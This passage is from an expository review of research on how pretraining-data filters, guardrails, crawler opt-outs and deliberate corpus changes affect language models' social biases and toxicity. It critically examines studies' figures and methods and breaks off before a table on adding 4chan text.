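The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For minorities and people from formerly colonised countries, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions of every group. Two quality filters modelled on GPT-3's removed far more, and removed mentions of men at higher rates than mentions of women. The one trained to recognise pages like those Reddit users link to removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of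 Western women.

These rates imply that the quality filters changed the balance of the sexes more than the blocklist did. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. The blocklist alone would reduce that to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based filter would raise it to 24.7%. These figures don't measure how the remaining pages portray women. The occupation that the harm filters removed most often for Western women was "pornographic actor", so part of the gap between the sexes comes from the filters working as intended.

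Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the blocklist to single sentences, but C4's developers dropped the whole page if it contained one listed word. A long biography that uses the word "sex" once would lose one sentence in this test but be removed entirely from C4. The real losses are therefore larger than the percentages they reported, and the gap between groups could also differ.

They also checked whether quality filters remove harmful text as a side effect, and found that the filters mostly don't. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged. A filter trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones, according to the paper's table (its text gives 93.5%). Both filters therefore raised the share of flagged sentences in the text, the Reddit-based one by about a quarter. The invented blocklist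 in the previous section raised the hostile share of a corpus in the same way.

Many of the flagged sentences may not be harmful, which affects how much this matters. The C4 blocklist's five most frequent matches included "sex" and "dick", and since every sentence in the sample names a person, some matches for "dick" may be the name Dick. A second list, of racist and misogynist terms, most often matched phrases such as "slave" and "married to", which are common in histories and biographies. The toxicity classifiers also gave conflicting results. Of the 2,649 sentences flagged by the classifier used for the open Dolma corpus, a widely used profanity detector flagged only 36%.

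### Filters, guardrails and human judges

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared filters with guardrails, which are models that block chatbot prompts and answers they classify as unsafe. Guardrails operate after training, so they affect what users see, not what the model learns. If filters and guardrails both flag text about the same groups, those groups could be scarce in both the training corpus and the chatbot's answers.

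The audit covered four filters and three guardrails, from Meta, Alibaba and an academic project. The researchers ran them on sentences from about 103,000 Common Crawl pages. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
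| Hatebase slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard (Meta) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge (academic) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Among the filters, only the C4 blocklist flagged transgender mentions much more often, while the slur list and the Dolma classifier flagged them slightly less often. The paper's conclusion that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups is therefore too broad.

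Stranisci and colleagues calculated the percentages on a pool of 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't mean that the blocklist would remove three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. If the blocklist flagged one in a thousand sentences about beekeepers and the other filters flagged none, its rate for beekeepers in this pool would be 100%, although it would remove only 0.1% of sentences about them. The published rates also don't quite fit this description of the pool. For sentences about men, the four filters' rates add up to only 77%, but the total should be at least 100% if at least one filter flagged each sentence.

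The rates for Central America are especially hard to interpret. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of these sentences, while HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 0.4%. The paper doesn't list the words that matched, so a reader can't tell whether an ambiguous word caused the result. The sentences may also come from pornographic sites that sort videos by nationality, which would explain why the guardrails flagged nearly all of them too. The slur list's rate of 0.2% implies that the sample had at least 400 sentences, but these could all come from a few sites that repeat the same phrases, and the paper's confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent. Listing the matched words and counting the separate sites would help to identify the cause. Hong and colleagues did a similar check when they read captions containing "black" and "white", found that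 most described clothing, and left both words out of their analysis.

The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the figures for women and transgender people. The guardrails agreed most with the C4 blocklist, so they may have flagged sentences about these groups more often because more of those sentences were sexual. Running the guardrails on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name would show whether naming the group itself affects flagging.

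Two linguistics undergraduates interning on the project then read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove the document. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters had flagged and 91.3% of the content that guardrails had flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence describing how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, but they would have kept it. The two agreed 85% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

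Two people of similar age and training can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful. They also saw only a sentence and had to imagine the rest of the page, so a mild sentence from a vicious page would look safe to them. The researchers had picked many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample presumably had fewer clear cases than flagged text usually does. People may therefore want to keep well under 88.5% of all flagged text, though the examples suggest that the share isn't small.

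The guardrails also flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the sentences that had passed every filter. Alibaba's guardrail put 23% of those it flagged in its category for politically sensitive topics. All three flagged a sentence accusing the Democrats of using asylum to bring foreigners into the country as part of a voter drive. The annotators would have kept 54 sentences because the sentences expressed political views. Filtering pretraining data with such a guardrail could remove political opinion that the older filters leave in.

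### Websites that turn crawlers away

Site owners affect the corpus before any filter runs, by telling crawlers to stay out. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply text to training corpora. *Who sets the consent signal?* reports that the audit found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supply the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) asked whether reliable news sites block crawlers more than unreliable ones. They took reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and read the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable sites and 493 misinformation sites. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In May 2025, 48% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites barred Common Crawl's crawler. The gap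 had grown quickly, since only 23% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler in September 2023.

Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference. Reputable and misinformation sites behaved similarly among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites, but they diverged further down the ranking. A site can also refuse to send pages to a crawler whatever its robots.txt file says, and the two groups differed less in how often they did this. About a quarter of each refused requests that claimed to come from Anthropic's ClaudeBot. For another crawler name linked to Anthropic, 18% of reputable sites and 10% of misinformation sites refused.

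Two American consultancies add a political claim in *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), a press release from Innovating for the Public Good. They report that among 153 US news and political outlets, centre-left and highly factual ones block the most AI crawlers, while conservative, far-right and less factual ones block far fewer. They conclude that the text available for training leans conservative and unreliable. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues support the reliability claim with a much larger sample, but they group centre-left and centre-right outlets together as reputable, so their main comparison doesn't test the political claim. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both rely on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. The press release gives no blocking rates, and the consultancies want lawmakers to regulate AI, so the political claim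 needs an independent check.

Platform defaults, rather than site owners, often determine whether an ordinary website opts out of AI training. *Who sets the consent signal?* examined 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found that between 0.7% and 3.8% opted out. On the Czech list, the default settings of hosting and shop platforms accounted for 78% of opt-outs, compared with 15% to 20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany. A Czech shop may therefore be missing from a corpus because of the software it rents, but its absence probably has little effect on a model's attitudes. Newspapers have more influence on how a corpus portrays governments and social groups.

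Text from sites that block crawlers can still end up in training data, since crawlers can ignore robots.txt and older copies stay in the archive. Later filters may also offset some of the loss. When Lucy and colleagues set a Reddit-based quality filter to keep a tenth of all pages, it kept 32% of those from news and media sites. A developer who used this filter might still end up with plenty of news despite the blocking, but from a different mix of outlets.

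### From missing text to a model's behaviour

The same audit result can support opposite predictions about a model. The C4 blocklist removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language, which might make a model worse at understanding speakers of the variety. If many of those documents were spam and explicit lyrics, removing them might also make the model's portrayal of those speakers less crude. The amount of data removed does not reliably predict the size of the effect, as the DALL·E 2 filters showed.

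Measuring how a filter affects a model requires training models on both the filtered and unfiltered data. *FineVision* (2025) cites one such experiment by Pouget and colleagues, who restricted image-caption data to English. This reduced the model's understanding of other cultures and its performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups, but raised its scores on Western-centred tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have counted the filter as an improvement. The experiment measured the model's abilities, so detecting a change in its attitudes would need a separate test.

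## Experiments that change how a corpus portrays social groups

Researchers can test whether a corpus's portrayal of a group affects a model's attitude toward that group by training the same model twice, changing only the descriptions of the group in some documents. If the two models' scores on the same test differ by more than chance would explain, the changed text caused the difference.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of the pretraining of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The results varied by chance from run to run, even with the same starting point and documents, probably because of how training divides the work among many chips. The researchers therefore ran each version three or five times and compared the averages.

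Researchers also have to choose how much to change the corpus. Swapping a few words in each document preserves its topic, style and length, but may be too small a change to affect the model. Deleting whole documents is more likely to affect it, but also changes the mix of sources and the frequency of unrelated words, so the cause of any effect is harder to identify.

Training from scratch on each version of a corpus is expensive, so most researchers continue pretraining an existing model on text with a known slant, such as partisan news, Chinese state media or novels from a particular decade. This is weaker evidence about pretraining than training from scratch would provide. It may understate the effect of a slanted corpus because the model has already learned from a great deal of other text about the group. It may also overstate the effect because recently added documents influence the model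 more. Nobody knows which error is larger in a given case.

The new text also usually differs from the old in more than its slant. A model trained on a million tweets will start to write in the style of tweets, and people are ruder on Twitter than in most of what they publish. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing two models trained on tweets with opposite slants, rather than comparing either one with the original model.

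### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, built six corpora of about the same size. Three consisted of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, and three of Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. They used a classifier to remove hateful text, partly to test whether ordinary partisan writing has an effect without open abuse. They then continued pretraining two older models on each corpus: GPT-2, which generates text, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words.

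The researchers measured political lean with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic score (left to right) and a social score (liberal to conservative), each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the total probabilities of words like "agree" and words like "disagree". GPT-2 generated a reply to each statement, and another model classified whether the reply agreed with the statement.

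Left-leaning corpora generally moved the models left, and right-leaning corpora moved them right. Most of the shifts were small, but training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Feng and colleagues give an average change in RoBERTa's social score of 1.60 for Reddit and 0.64 for news. These figures can't be averages of the sizes of the shifts, because the six-point shift alone would bring the average for the three Reddit corpora to at least 2.0. Shifts in opposite directions have probably cancelled out. News had the larger effect on the economic score, with an average change of 0.90 compared with 0.61 for Reddit.

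Training RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes. If this is because its original pretraining limits how far later text can move it, the small shifts don't show what the same corpora would do to a model trained on nothing else. The questionnaire may also be too crude to register some changes. It allows only four answers per statement, so whether a small change in probabilities changes the answer depends on how close the model was to the boundary between two answers. Feng and colleagues add that critics find the questionnaire's statements vague and biased toward libertarian answers.

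Their second experiment is more relevant here, because a political score doesn't measure attitudes toward social groups. They fine-tuned the four RoBERTa models with a left or right slant on the same tens of thousands of labelled posts and tested how well each recognised hate speech. The table gives the scores for seven of the ten target groups.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
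|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

All four models were better at recognising hate speech against Black people than against white people, but the gap was 4.7 points for the left-leaning Reddit model and 1.2 for the right-leaning one. The models had identical fine-tuning, so the partisan text must have had an effect that persisted through it. For example, the left-leaning models flagged a post complaining about "race mixing with asians", but neither right-leaning model did. The right-leaning models flagged a joke about priests abusing children as hateful toward Christians, while the left-leaning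 models did not flag it.

Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people. The table supports this only in part, since the right-leaning Reddit model had the lowest score for men. It also had the lowest score for six of the other nine groups, so training on Reddit posts may have made it a worse classifier. Most differences between models are only one or two points, and the scores for individual groups have no error ranges. On the full test, scores from repeated runs of the same model varied by a few tenths of a point, and the variation within a single group is probably larger.

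### Attitudes toward "us" and "them"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested for a more general attitude, the tendency to favour one's own group over others. They had each of 77 models write 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", then used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. They measured ingroup solidarity as the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive, divided by the odds that a "They are" sentence is. Outgroup hostility is the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative, divided by the odds that a "We are" sentence is. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the two kinds of sentence. They adjusted both ratios for sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

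The researchers prompted 56 of the models, mostly base models, with only the words "We are" or "They are". Of these, 52 showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility, with overall odds ratios of 1.93 and 2.15, respectively. The paper describes the first result as "93% more likely", but it is the odds that are 93% higher. If 30% of "They are" sentences were positive, an odds ratio of 1.93 would mean that about 45% of "We are" sentences were positive, or 1.5 times the share.

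Human-written sentences from four web corpora gave ratios of 1.68 and 1.70, so the models' bias toward "us" was about as strong as that of the text they learn from. Some of this bias may have little to do with group feeling, because on the web "We are" often introduces a company describing itself, and "They are" may refer to a pair of shoes. Hu and colleagues report that controlling for sentence topic made little difference, but this doesn't entirely rule out that explanation, because companies and their critics may write about the same topic.

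The match between models and corpora is only a correlation. To test for causation, the researchers further trained 12 models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. They call this fine-tuning, but it is closer to continued pretraining, since the models were learning to predict the next word of ordinary posts. Ingroup solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61 and outgroup hostility from 1.83 to 6.50. The models became less positive about both "us" and "them", and solidarity rose because the drop was smaller for "us". The study compared the retrained models with the originals, so some of the increase may come from how people write on Twitter, whatever their politics. Training on non-political tweets as well would have shown how much.

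They then trained the smallest GPT-2 on the full set of tweets and on six reduced versions, which left out half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing half made little difference. Removing all of either kind reduced both measures, and removing all of both returned them to roughly the model's original levels or below, with ingroup solidarity close to 1.

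The reduction in both measures is surprising, because it suggests that deleting praise of one's own side made the model less hostile to the other side, even though attacks on the other side were still in the training data. If so, a developer who filters out only hostile text would leave in some of the text that contributes to the hostility. The result would also support the persona account, on which a model infers what kind of person is speaking. If models learned only local associations, deleting praise of "us" should not change what they write about "them".

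However, the measures themselves could produce this result, because each compares the same two sets of sentences. In this invented example, removing praise changes only the "We are" sentences.

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They are", both models | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| "We are", trained on all tweets | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| "We are", trained without ingroup praise | 20% | 48% | 32% |

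For a model trained on all the tweets, the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative are 50/50, or 1, and the odds for "We are" are 20/80, or 0.25. Outgroup hostility, the ratio of the two odds, is therefore 4. Training without the praise raises the odds for "We are" to 32/68, or 0.47, and lowers outgroup hostility to 2.1, although the second model's "They are" sentences are negative exactly as often as the first's. Removing attacks on "them" can lower ingroup solidarity in the same way.

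How much of the real result this arithmetic explains depends on what replaced the praise. If neutral sentences had replaced all of it, outgroup hostility in the example would have stayed at 4. The paper's preprint of the same title (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing ingroup praise from the Republican tweets shifted "We are" sentences toward neutral, which suggests that the arithmetic may not be the whole explanation. The simplest check would be to compare the share of "They are" sentences that were negative under each version.

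Two features of the deletions could also have reduced both measures. The program counted any sentence containing a word such as "we" or "our" as being about "us", so it would have removed a sentence that praised one side while mocking the other. Deleting sentences also left less text to train on, and the model went through it only once, so it may have changed less during training. None of the seven versions tested this second explanation by deleting the same number of sentences at random.

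Even if the cross-effect is real, "they" does not refer to a particular group, so a model that becomes harsher about "they" might not become harsher about immigrants or Catholics. The examples from the partisan models are mostly about political opponents.

### Swapping pronouns during pretraining

Gender is convenient for experiments because English marks it with a few pronouns that a program can swap. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues, who built the open Pythia models, swapped masculine and feminine pronouns in the last part of the pretraining data. Nadkarni and colleagues confirmed that swapping pronouns reduces gender bias. They used two OLMo 2 models, with about one billion and seven billion parameters, at a much earlier stage of training.

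They measured bias with WinoBias, a set of sentence pairs that mention two professions and a pronoun. In one sentence, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design", and the model has to say which of them "she" refers to. The paired sentence uses "he" instead. Bias is the difference in the model's accuracy between sentences where the pronoun fits the stereotype for the profession and sentences where it doesn't.

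The researchers picked the pairs on which the model got the stereotypical version right and the other version wrong. They found the training documents that mentioned those professions and changed every pronoun of the stereotypical gender to the other gender. Then, starting from a saved copy of each model, they repeated the next stretch of training with the altered documents, for 500 steps with the smaller model and 150 with the larger. Bias fell in both models, for professions associated with men and for those associated with women, and fell further in the smaller model, which had been more biased.

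The researchers picked pairs on which the model showed bias, but some of those wrong answers will have been due to chance. If they had only compared the scores before and after, bias would have seemed to fall even with no change to the text. To avoid this, they also repeated the same stretch of training with the original documents, so that any improvement due to chance would affect both sets of scores equally.

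The intervention reversed the imbalance instead of removing it. After the change, a document that mentioned a mechanic might contain no "he", even for people who weren't mechanics. This is a good test of whether pronouns matter, but it doesn't show what a corpus with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns would do. The altered stretch was also a tiny part of pretraining, and nobody knows whether the effect would last through the rest of it.

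Experiments on factual knowledge by Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that this kind of intervention misses much of the relevant text, and they don't claim that pronouns are the only cause of the bias. They took facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of France, and repeated the last stretch of training without any document that mentioned both France and Paris. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Only removing every document that mentioned either term stopped the learning completely, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the text. The knowledge that remained after the narrower removal may have come from earlier training or from combining several documents. Stereotypes could work similarly. A model might associate nurses with women partly because of text that never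 mentions a nurse and a woman together, and swapping pronouns near the word "nurse" would leave that text unchanged.

### Balancing a small corpus from scratch

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used very small corpora to make training from scratch practical. BabyLMs come from a research competition that limits training text to about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have heard. The text includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Training one of their models took about 30 hours on a single chip, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a standard model from 2018 that learns to fill in missing words.

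Words for men and boys made up 2.07% of the corpus, and words for women and girls 1.03%. To balance them, Trhlik and colleagues added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the genders switched. For example, a sentence about a king and his sons would be copied as one about a queen and her daughters. This made the corpus 59% larger, so they also trained a model on a control corpus in which they had duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

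The model trained on the balanced corpus learned some features of language more slowly than the model trained on the original corpus, though with longer training it nearly caught up. Its bias score stayed clearly lower. The control model showed the same loss of ability, but its bias fell only slightly.

The control is especially useful because more capable models tend to score as more biased. The correlation between ability and bias was 0.75 across 16 standard models and 0.83 across nine BabyLMs. A model has to learn what people say about nurses before it can repeat the stereotype, so almost any damage to its grasp of language could make it look fairer. The control model lost as much ability without a similar fall in bias, so loss of ability can't explain most of the improvement. The researchers repeated the balanced training with four random starting points and got similar results each time.

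Trhlik and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite the corpus, changing references to gender and race at random. This reduced bias more than switching genders did, and the trained model's command of language improved slightly. Earlier researchers had found much the same with RoBERTa, using about 800 times as much computing power. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting also made the wording more varied and tidied up some badly written sentences. Testing a corpus that the same language model had paraphrased without changing gender or race would help separate these effects from those of changing gender and race.

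Results from such small models may not apply to large ones. Trhlik and colleagues applied several known methods of reducing bias to BERT and to their small model, and found a correlation of 0.98 between the resulting changes in bias and ability in the two models. But their statistic uses whichever weighting of bias and ability gives the best match, so a high value is easy to get with only about eight methods to compare. Both models also fill in missing words, unlike the models behind chatbots. The researchers recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, which others should then test on larger models.

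Word swapping is harder to extend from gender to religion and nationality. Switching "he" and "she" usually leaves a sensible sentence, but replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in an article about Ramadan does not. Small corpora also contain very little text about most groups. Words related to Muslims make up 0.007% of the BabyLM corpus, or about 7,000 words out of 100 million, compared with about two million words for men and boys. To change how that corpus portrays Muslims, a researcher would probably have to add text, which would also increase the amount of coverage.

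### When tests of bias disagree

All these experiments depend on tests of bias, which critics say often give conflicting results. A model trained on a balanced corpus might score better on one test but still be just as biased when measured by another. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that tests of a model's internal preferences have only a limited correlation with tests based on practical tasks.

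Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared several kinds of test on the same three models. These were VaultGemma, a base model trained with differential privacy, and two ordinary base models from Google's Gemma series. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence a model by capping the example's effect and adding random noise. The researchers expected that this might weaken stereotypes.

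The first four rows of the table come from tests on fixed sentences. The score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, so 50 is neutral. The last four rows come from text that the models wrote. They give the average gap, in percentage points, between how often text about men and text about women was positive, neutral or negative. "Regard" means how favourably the text portrays the person, and "sentiment" means its overall tone.

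| Test | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, missing word | 62.62 | 64.36 | 66.57 |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 51.95 | 54.05 | 57.56 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.04 | 62.96 | 64.34 |
| WinoBias, grammar gives no clue | 50.25 | 58.84 | 62.12 |
| Regard, BOLD prompts | 0.75 | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| Regard, HolisticBias prompts | 2.35 | 0.90 | 1.96 |
| Sentiment, BOLD prompts | 2.60 | 6.46 | 2.25 |
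| Sentiment, HolisticBias prompts | 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

VaultGemma looks the least biased on all four tests of probabilities but on only one of the four tests of written text. Across four cases, including comparisons between Black and white people, it had the smallest gap in regard in three and never had the smallest gap in sentiment.

One reason for the disagreement is that a model may rarely write either sentence in a pair. If it gives a stereotype a probability of two in a trillion and the opposite statement one in a trillion, the test counts this as a preference for the stereotype, even though users will almost never see either sentence. The score also does not measure the strength of the preference, so a model that barely favours the stereotype on 60% of items scores the same as one that strongly favours it on 60%.

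Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Each set of written texts came from 6,020 prompts. If these were spread evenly over men, women, Black people and white people, chance could easily shift a gap by a point or two, which is as large as many of the differences in the table. Other tests were too hard for the models. On a multiple-choice test with three options, VaultGemma answered 31% to 36% of the answerable questions correctly, about the same as guessing, so its nearly neutral stereotype scores on that test mean little.

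The study can't establish how differential privacy affects bias, because the three models also differ in size or family. Its relevant finding for the corpus experiments is that the ranking of models depends on the test. This is less of a problem when two models differ only in their training text, because a reliable change in any score then shows that the text changed something in the model, though it would still be unclear whether users would notice.

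The experiments have complementary weaknesses. Hu and colleagues scored sentences that the models wrote, but they used existing models and compared them with versions that hadn't been trained on Twitter. Trhlik and colleagues trained models from scratch with a proper control, but their tests compare the probabilities of fixed words and sentences. Nadkarni and colleagues picked out a model's answers in the same way. To find out whether a balanced corpus changes what a model writes, someone would have to train larger models from scratch, because BabyLMs' command of language is too weak for more realistic tests.

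## Experiments that remove toxic or dangerous text before training

Several teams have trained models with a billion or more parameters from scratch to see how removing offensive or dangerous text from the training data changes them. Developers remove slurs and insults to make a model less disposed to write them, but they remove instructions for making weapons to limit what it knows.

### Less toxic output, weaker detection

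In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on corpora that differed in age, sources or filtering. To measure toxicity, they scored every document with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely readers are to find a text insulting, threatening or profane. They removed documents that scored above a cutoff for some models, and the least toxic documents for others.

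The table compares models trained on filtered versions of C4 with one trained on all of it. The researchers used C4 without its usual blocklist. To measure toxic output, they had each model continue a set of prompts and counted the continuations that Perspective rated as toxic. To measure how well each model could detect toxic text, they fine-tuned it on posts labelled offensive or inoffensive and tested it on other posts.

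| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved the model's toxic output but also made the model worse at detecting toxic text. Its scores fell 1% to 2% on two of the four detection tests and 8% to 10% on the two hardest, which consist of posts that people wrote to fool classifiers.

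The smaller drops may be due to chance, since Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once. The paper also gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, one alongside the toxicity filters and one alongside the quality filters. The two sets differ by 1.9 points on one detection test and 1.6 on another, about as large as the drops most of the filters seemed to cause.

Question answering may have declined only because the model had less text to learn from, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. That explains the decline in toxicity detection less well, because a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 slightly improved detection. All the models also had the same fine-tuning on labelled posts, so explicit examples of offensive text didn't make up for what the strictly filtered model lacked.

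Filtering out low-quality text raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. One likely reason is that books score high on quality and contain a lot of profanity and sexual content. But removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic output, by almost 10%, so the content of books can't be the whole explanation.

These figures for toxic output have a weakness, because Perspective both selected the training text and graded the results. A model could do well by avoiding text that Perspective scores as toxic, whether or not people would find it offensive. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, had already checked this with human raters. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and others on filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 22% of the documents. Given 25 attempts at each toxic prompt, the unfiltered model produced at least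 one toxic continuation 87% of the time, compared with 41% for the most strictly filtered model. The raters agreed that filtering made the output less toxic.

After strong filtering or other strong measures against toxicity, human raters judged that most of the continuations the Perspective toxicity classifier still scored as very likely toxic were harmless. Among the continuations Perspective flagged from the most strictly filtered model, 30% contained the word "gay". Once toxic output is rare, a further fall in the score may therefore mean only that the model mentions gay people less often.

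Filtering made toxic text only modestly harder to detect in this study too. Welbl and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's internal state. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 under the strictest filter.

### Minority dialects and identity terms

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models predicted different kinds of text. The strictest filter raised the loss per token by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 on the most toxic. Overall, the resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Some of this decline must come from training on only a fifth of the documents, but the study didn't train a model on a random fifth for comparison.

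Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others, which a general shortage of text would not explain. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African American Language started with a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English, 5.53 compared with 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

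A model can have a higher loss on text about a group without being more hostile to the group. Welbl and colleagues' strictly filtered model was worse than the unfiltered model at predicting African American Language, but when both were prompted with tweets in the dialect, human raters found the filtered model's continuations less toxic. The average toxicity rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 for the filtered model and 0.11 for the unfiltered one, although each average rests on only 100 samples.

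The loss can also hide large changes in behaviour. Welbl and colleagues prove this for programs that discard some of a model's outputs after it has written them. If such a program lets through every text with a probability of at least ε, then the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n

If a program discards 99% of outputs about women and nothing else, then ε is 0.01, and the loss on a 100-token text about a woman rises by at most 0.046 per token. This increase is small even though the system has almost stopped writing about women.

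Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger effects on dialects and identity terms, but they made GPT-2 less toxic after pretraining instead of filtering its pretraining data. They either fine-tuned it on inoffensive comments or used a toxicity classifier to steer or screen its output. One steering method multiplied perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss per token) by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

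They also took pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects, gave the models the first half of each tweet, and asked crowdworkers to judge the completions. The detoxified models went off topic more often than plain GPT-2, especially when the prompt was in African American Language.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the toxicity classifier's training data. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for rudeness, and many hateful comments name the minority they attack. A classifier trained on this data learns to treat the dialect and the names of minorities as signs of toxicity, and any method that relies on it will make the model less likely to use either. The same reasoning applies to a filter used before pretraining, which is presumably why the two 2021 studies agree.

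Both studies are old, and the models and classifiers have since changed. Later work supports parts of their findings. Longpre and colleagues confirmed in 2023 that toxicity filtering reduces toxic output and weakens a model's ability to detect toxicity, but they didn't test dialects. Deas and colleagues found in 2025 that most newer filters still give African American Language lower scores, though the doubts described earlier about their samples still apply. Neither result shows how much a model trained today would lose from filtering.

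### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues advised developers to preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and to curb toxic output later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small model from the series that led to Olmo 3, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps and trained each version twice.

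As expected, the base models became more toxic as the share rose to 20%. The researchers then tried several ways to reduce this toxicity. One was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which finds the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activity toward the harmless side while the model writes. A third was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

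The table compares the clean models with those trained on 10% 4chan text. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts, and the scores are Perspective's ratings of the models' output, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a treatment damages the model.

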